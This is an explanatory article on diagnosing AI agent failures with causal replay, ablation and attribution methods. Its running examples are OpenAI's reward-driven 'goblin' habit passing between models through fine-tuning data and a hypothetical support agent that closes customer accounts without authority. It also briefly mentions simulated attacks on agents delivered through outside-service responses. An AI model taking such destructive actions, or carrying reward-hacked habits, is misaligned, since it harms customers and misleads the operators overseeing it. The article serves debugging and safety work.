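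The reward applied only in training with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers produced without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training both with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if goblin mentions doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, they might also double from one to two per 10,000 ordinary answers. A system prompt can't affect answers produced without it, so the shared rise is good evidence that training had changed the model itself.

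OpenAI describes a loop that could strengthen the habit. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins. Engineers reuse some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so somebody had to check the keyword matches.

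OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered them out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction there not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports. The instruction suppressed the mentions in Codex but didn't change what the model had learned.

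### Common source or propagation

Epidemiologists classify outbreaks partly by how the number of new cases changes over time. State of Oregon's *Descriptive Epidemiology* (2024) lists common-source outbreaks, propagated outbreaks, in which the illness passes from person to person, and mixed outbreaks. A common source may expose people once, like a bad dish at a wedding, or for weeks, like a contaminated well. Cases from a single meal typically rise and fall quickly, while propagated outbreaks tend to come in waves as each group of patients infects the next.

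Anthropic's faults were common sources. A misrouted request didn't make another customer's request more likely to go wrong, and new cases from that fault should have stopped once engineers fixed the servers. The outdated billing article would also be a common source. The 30 affected sessions trace back to it, and then to the search index that staff rebuilt on 3 June. If the new index had accidentally included a folder of archived pages, the company could correct the index and check for other old articles in that folder.

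The goblins look more like a mixed outbreak. The Nerdy reward was a common source, but the habit could then pass from one model to the next through fine-tuning data. Removing the reward would not remove the examples it had helped produce, so OpenAI also had to filter the data.

The rise in mentions across several models is consistent with propagation but doesn't prove it, because a faulty reward that stayed in use would also produce a rise each time. GPT-5.5 doesn't rule out either explanation, because it began training before OpenAI had identified the reward. The creature words in its fine-tuning data show that the habit could have passed to the new model through that data, but not how much of the increase came that way. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without those examples.

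An agent that writes to its own memory can pass on a mistake within a day, even without training. In ten of the support company's 40 cases, the agent never retrieved the outdated article. Some of those cases may be unrelated, but others could involve customers for whom the agent had retrieved it in an earlier session. The agent might have saved a note such as "close account if unable to pay by due date" and followed it the next time the customer wrote. Correcting the search index would leave those notes in place. The company should therefore search the saved memory for the article's rule, including paraphrases, and add a column to the line list showing whether the agent had retrieved the article in an earlier session with each customer.

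## Testing the suspected cause by changing one thing

The agent had retrieved the outdated billing article in 30 of the support company's 40 cases but in only a tenth of the comparison runs. The article is therefore a likely cause, although some other difference between the sessions could still explain the link. If the article causes closures, replacing it and leaving everything else unchanged should lower the failure rate. Anyone with a saved state can repeat this test hundreds of times.

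### Replacing the article

The company restores the session of 3 June to the point just before the agent closed the account, with the outdated article in the context. In 300 samples from this state, the agent tries to close the account 12 times. The company then makes a second copy of this state, replaces the outdated article with the current one, and draws another 300 samples. This time the agent tries to close the account once.

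If the article makes no difference, each of the 13 attempts is about equally likely to fall in either group, much like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 1, in either direction, would then happen about three times in a thousand (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.003). The company should alternate between the two versions as it samples, so that any change on the vendor's side affects both.

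*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that search for information. It deletes one of the ten documents in a search result, reuses the recorded steps up to that point, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this for every document at every search step. The paper attributes any change in the agent's later behavior to the missing document. If the model samples its output, that attribution is safe only for averages over many runs.

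The point where a rerun starts affects its result. By step nine, the agent may already have written that the account is due for closure under company policy. If the company replaces the article only then, that sentence stays in the history and makes the article look less important than it was. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such an edit measures only the effect of what the agent reads from then on. To measure the total effect, investigators have to start before the suspected cause appeared. They also have to start there if the agent has already marked the account as "pending closure", because a corrected history would then contradict the account record.

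### Small edits and irrelevant edits

The two articles probably differ in more than one rule. The current one might be shorter or friendlier, or might mention payment plans more often, and any of these could affect the agent. The company therefore also needs to test smaller edits. Here are invented results for four versions of the saved state.

| Article in the context | Attempts to close the account in 300 samples |
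|---|---|
| Outdated article, unchanged | 12 |
| Current article | 1 |
| Outdated article, with a sentence about paper bills replaced by another of equal length | 11 |
| Outdated article, with the closure rule replaced by a neutral sentence of equal length | 2 |

The edit to the paper-bills sentence is a control, needed because almost any change to the text can alter a model's behaviour, as Angell and colleagues found with paraphrases. Equal length matters because changing the length moves everything after the edit, and may even cause the harness to shorten the history. If the control edit had also cut the attempts to one or two, the company would have learned only that the model's behaviour from this state is sensitive to edits in general. One control edit could have no effect by luck, so it's better to try several.

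Replacing the whole article with the current one removes the old rule but also adds a new one, which might prevent closures whatever their cause. Using the neutral sentence instead removes the old rule without adding another. With neither rule in the context, the agent made only two closure attempts, so the old rule probably caused the original closures.

A failure sometimes depends on where a text appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took a wrong claim out of a model's own reasoning and attributed the same words to a user, a tool or a memory. The models then corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The support company could test this by moving a saved note, word for word, into a message from the customer.

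*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) sorts faults in a model's context into information that is missing, degraded, buried or polluted. These categories are useful for choosing which edits to try. If the search had returned both articles, the company could move the current one to the top to see whether it had been buried, or delete the old one to see whether it had polluted the context.

### Finding the decisive step

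These edits test a cause that someone already suspects. But in a run of fifty steps, there may be no obvious cause to test, and the harm may appear long after the mistake that led to it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run has several, they choose the earliest.

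Causal Agent Replay, a tool that Shah published in June 2026, uses experiments to look for the step that caused a failure. It keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step and reruns the agent from that step many times with the model unchanged. If far fewer runs end badly, the outcome still depended on something at or after that step. The tool can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on.

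In the support session, the results might look like this.

| Step redrawn | What the agent originally did | Runs that still end in an attempt to close the account |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Searched the help centre and opened the outdated article | 2% |
| 6 | Looked up the customer's payment history | 4% |
| 9 | Sent the command to close the account | 4% |
| 10 | Told the customer that the account was closed | 100% |

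Redrawing a step also repeats every later step, so the step with the largest effect is not necessarily the cause. Redrawing step three prevents the closure in 98% of runs, compared with 96% for step nine, but it also repeats step nine. For the same reason, redrawing a harmless earlier step, such as looking up the payment history, appears to prevent the closure in 96% of runs.

Shah handles this confound by placing the cause at the point of commitment, the latest step where redrawing still has an effect (the 95% interval for the effect excludes zero). After that step, the outcome is settled. In the table, the point of commitment is step nine.

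With large samples, the rule can select a step that had little effect. Suppose the agent had announced the closure at step eight and sent the command at step nine, and that redrawing step nine prevented the closure in only 3% of runs. With 300 samples, the interval would exclude zero, so investigators following the rule would select step nine, even though the closure was almost certain after the announcement. Investigators should therefore decide in advance how large an effect must be to count, such as 20 percentage points.

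For a rare failure, the point of commitment is where the unlucky draw happened. It doesn't explain why the risk there was 4%, when an average session has a risk of 1 in 5,000. Finding the unlucky draw takes few samples, because ten from each state are enough to tell 4% from 100%. An investigator could test the middle of a fifty-step run, then repeatedly halve the range, and find the jump from 4% to 100% with about six states and 60 samples. Finding out what raised the risk to 4% takes far more samples. The company would need more than 1,000 from each state to tell the 2% risk at step three from the 4% risk at step six.

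Redrawing an early step can also change what the customer's later messages mean. If the agent now asks a different question, the customer's recorded "Yes, please" may seem to accept something the customer never agreed to. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) accepts this limit when it changes one of a chatbot's replies and then replays the user's recorded messages. Its results hold only for those messages, since a real user might have answered the new reply differently.

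When replays are expensive, a program can suggest which events to replay first. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained one to predict which events would prove most influential when replayed, using features such as an event's position in the flow of messages. On kinds of traces that were not in its training data, its top five choices included 93% of those events on average. However, the method assumes that replaying an event always gives the same result, which isn't true of a model that samples its output.

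### Failures that need two mistakes

Suppose that in another session the agent closes the account only if it both opens the outdated article and misreads the due date, and that each mistake recurs in 30% of redraws. If the company redraws one of these steps and keeps the other mistake, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%. Each step therefore seems to account for 70 percentage points of the failure rate. These add up to 140 points, which is more than the original 100. If the company redraws both steps, the rate falls to 9%, so the two mistakes together account for 91 points.

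Shah's tool divides those 91 points using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the original mistakes back one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the failure rate:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(v_1 - v_0) + (v_{12} - v_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455$$

Here $v_0$ is the failure rate when the company redraws both steps, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the rates when it keeps only one of the original mistakes, and $v_{12}$ is the rate when it keeps both. The other mistake's share is also 0.455, so the two shares add up to 0.91.

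Shah tested the method on a simulated run with two mistakes like these and a third step that didn't matter. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, with a total of 0.909 against a correct value of 0.91. In another simulation with three steps, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified the middle one. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are simple and known, but they are weak evidence that the tool will find the right cause in a real agent's run.

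Shah also leaves out real tools with side effects, such as a live payment system. The number of combinations doubles with every step and passes a million at 20 steps, so the tool samples orders at random. Some combinations make little sense, such as keeping the agent's original reply after redrawing the search that led to it.

### Asking a model to read the transcript

Asking a language model which step in a transcript went wrong takes much less work. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which three experts had marked the decisive error, which took them about 84 hours. The best of three prompting methods found the exact step only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter runs, a model that read the whole transcript at once did worse than random guessing.

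Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models found the exact step in 43–52% of short runs and 25–39% of long ones. The long-run percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, in which case a ten-point gap between two models would amount to about three runs.

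A more elaborate procedure also helps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace how an error spread. This scored 52.7% on Who&When, while the same models scored 15–18% when they read each transcript in one pass. On a text sample from Who&When Pro, a newer set whose creators inserted a known error into each run, DeFA scored 80.3%, compared with 68–72% for a single pass. An inserted error may be easier to spot than one that arises naturally.

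Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the experts' labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the labelled runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain, often because the agents had attempted the task several times, with a separate error in each attempt. GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones.

Counting such labels across many runs can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of simulated attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived in a response from an outside service. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the count is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. Having a model read a transcript is a good way to narrow the list of suspected causes, which the company then has to test.

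### A repair or a luckier draw

Changing something and running the agent again proves almost nothing about the cause of a rare failure, though engineers often check a diagnosis this way. From the saved state in the support case, even a useless change will be followed by a good result 96% of the time.

When failures are common, a run can also succeed by chance and appear to have been repaired. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan and colleagues tried to repair their 536 failed runs with several methods. Three restarted the task from the beginning. The others used SymTrace, the researchers' replay tool, to return to a chosen step, add an instruction and let the model continue live.

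| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the task again without advice | 3 | 6.9% |
| Show the agent its failed answer and ask it to look for mistakes | 3 | 4.3% |
| Have a separate agent criticise the failed answer | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay to the last step and intervene | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay to a random step and intervene | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay to a suspicious step and add an instruction suited to the symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

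Self-criticism was followed by success in 4.3% of failures, no better than plain reruns (top row). Without that comparison, someone could have credited self-criticism with those repairs. The targeted repair did almost three times as well as plain reruns, with one attempt instead of three, so luck is a poor explanation for it. But Luan and colleagues chose the step and the instruction together, and they had no group that received an irrelevant instruction at the suspicious step. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of restarting at a good place.

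*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes such a control. It simulates a back office in which agents issue refunds and update stock. A second model reads a failed run and replaces one action, and then the original agent continues five times. Canale and Soulis take the success rate of these five runs and subtract the rate when they replay the agent's own action at the same step. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate on 62 failures by 51.3 percentage points. The control mattered because replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time.

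A wrong diagnosis can also make things worse. In one of the failed runs, seven models rewrote an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one time out of five in the control. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent then never succeeded, compared with three times out of five without the change.

A repair can succeed without identifying the cause. An instruction never to close accounts would stop the support agent's closures whether they came from an old article, a bad memory note or a fault in the model. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same run, and they argue that blaming a single step often makes little sense.

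A failed repair can also be ambiguous, because the agent may not have carried out the change. Ma and colleagues classed 58% and 67% of the tests on their two harder sets of tasks as inconclusive, often for this reason. In one test, they told an agent to go straight to the bottom of a web page, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. The support company should likewise check that the edited article reached the model.

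### Causes inside the prompt and the model

If closures continue with a correct article and clean memory, the cause may be in the system prompt. Investigators can test this by removing parts of the prompt and measuring the failure rate each time, a method called prompt ablation. Anthropic used it to trace one of the Claude Code faults of April 2026.

For a rare failure, testing a 40-line prompt one line at a time would take 12,000 samples at 300 per line. Removing ten lines at a time, then dividing whichever group makes a difference, takes fewer. This also helps when two lines have the same effect. If one line tells the agent to resolve late accounts promptly and another tells it not to leave unpaid accounts open, removing either alone may change nothing. Again, it is better to replace the removed lines with neutral text of equal length than to leave a gap. None of this works for a hidden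 prompt that only the vendor can change.

A company that suspects its fine-tuned model is the cause can run the same saved states on the version from before fine-tuning. If only the tuned version tries to close accounts, something in the fine-tuning is probably responsible. To find out which dataset or reward, the developer has to train two models that differ only in the suspected one. Training also involves chance, so a fair test needs several models of each kind. That is very expensive for a large model, and results from a small one may not carry over. Changing two things at once makes the result ambiguous. OpenAI, for example, changed both the reward and the training data to fix the goblins, so a fall in mentions wouldn't show which had been responsible.

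Data attribution takes less compute to identify which training examples to suspect. It typically uses the model's gradients, which show how each training example would change the weights, to estimate which examples made a given output more likely. These estimates are approximate, so a high-ranking example still has to be tested by training a model without it.

Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a fact from the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Zheng and colleagues trained probes on small open-weight models to find the failing step in Who&When transcripts. On short runs, the probe for Qwen 0.5B was right 36.5% of the time, compared with 23.8% for the model's own answers with the best prompt. The probe's training on labelled examples may explain part of the gap, but the result still suggests that a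 model can hold information that has little influence on its output. So if a probe found "this customer wants to leave" in the support agent's activations, that alone wouldn't show that this information caused the closure.

Changing the activations is a stronger test. Zheng and colleagues took the step that certain parts of the model had focused on and fed it into the parts that write the answer. Qwen 0.5B's accuracy rose to 38.1%, which is evidence that the information had been available but poorly connected to the output. An investigator with access to the support agent's weights could weaken a suspected pattern and count the agent's attempts to close accounts, using a random change of the same size as the control.

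### Checking that the fix works

If the company corrects its search index so that the agent no longer finds archived articles, a test of this fix has to begin before the search at step three. Any later state already contains the old article, so the agent would keep closing accounts even if the fix worked.

The failure rate from that earlier point was 2% with the faulty index. The company could draw 1,000 samples with the corrected index and accept the fix if at most nine end in an attempt to close the account. An agent with the old 2% risk would pass this test less than 1% of the time, and one whose risk had fallen to 1 in 300 would pass more than 99% of the time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends checks like this, which test the distribution of outcomes over repeated runs, but notes that ordinary testing software doesn't support them. The company should spread the samples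 over several of its cases, since a fix that works for one customer's session may not work for others.

Next, the company puts the faulty index back in the isolated copy. If the index was the cause, the failure rate should return to about 2%, then fall again when the company restores the correction. If the failures don't come back, something else, such as the vendor's model, probably changed during the tests, and the correction may not be what reduced the failures.

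The company can also add the suspected cause to sessions that went well. It could insert the outdated article into replays of ordinary sessions from the southern region, where no session had included it. If the agent then tries to close accounts, the article can cause the failure without the north's faulty import. Pakhomov and Nijkamp include this kind of test among their four ways of editing an agent's history.

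The company makes the last check on the live system. It had 40 cases in 12 days and estimated that the article was responsible for about 29, so with similar traffic it should expect about 11 in the next 12 days. That result would be consistent with a fix that worked, but the company would still have to investigate the remaining cases, starting with any memory notes that repeat the old rule. It has to count attempts with the same case definition and classifier as before.

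A fix can also cause new failures. The company should replay sessions in which customers did ask to close their accounts and check that the agent still closes them. Some of those replays will fail by chance, so the company should compare the failure rates with and without the fix.
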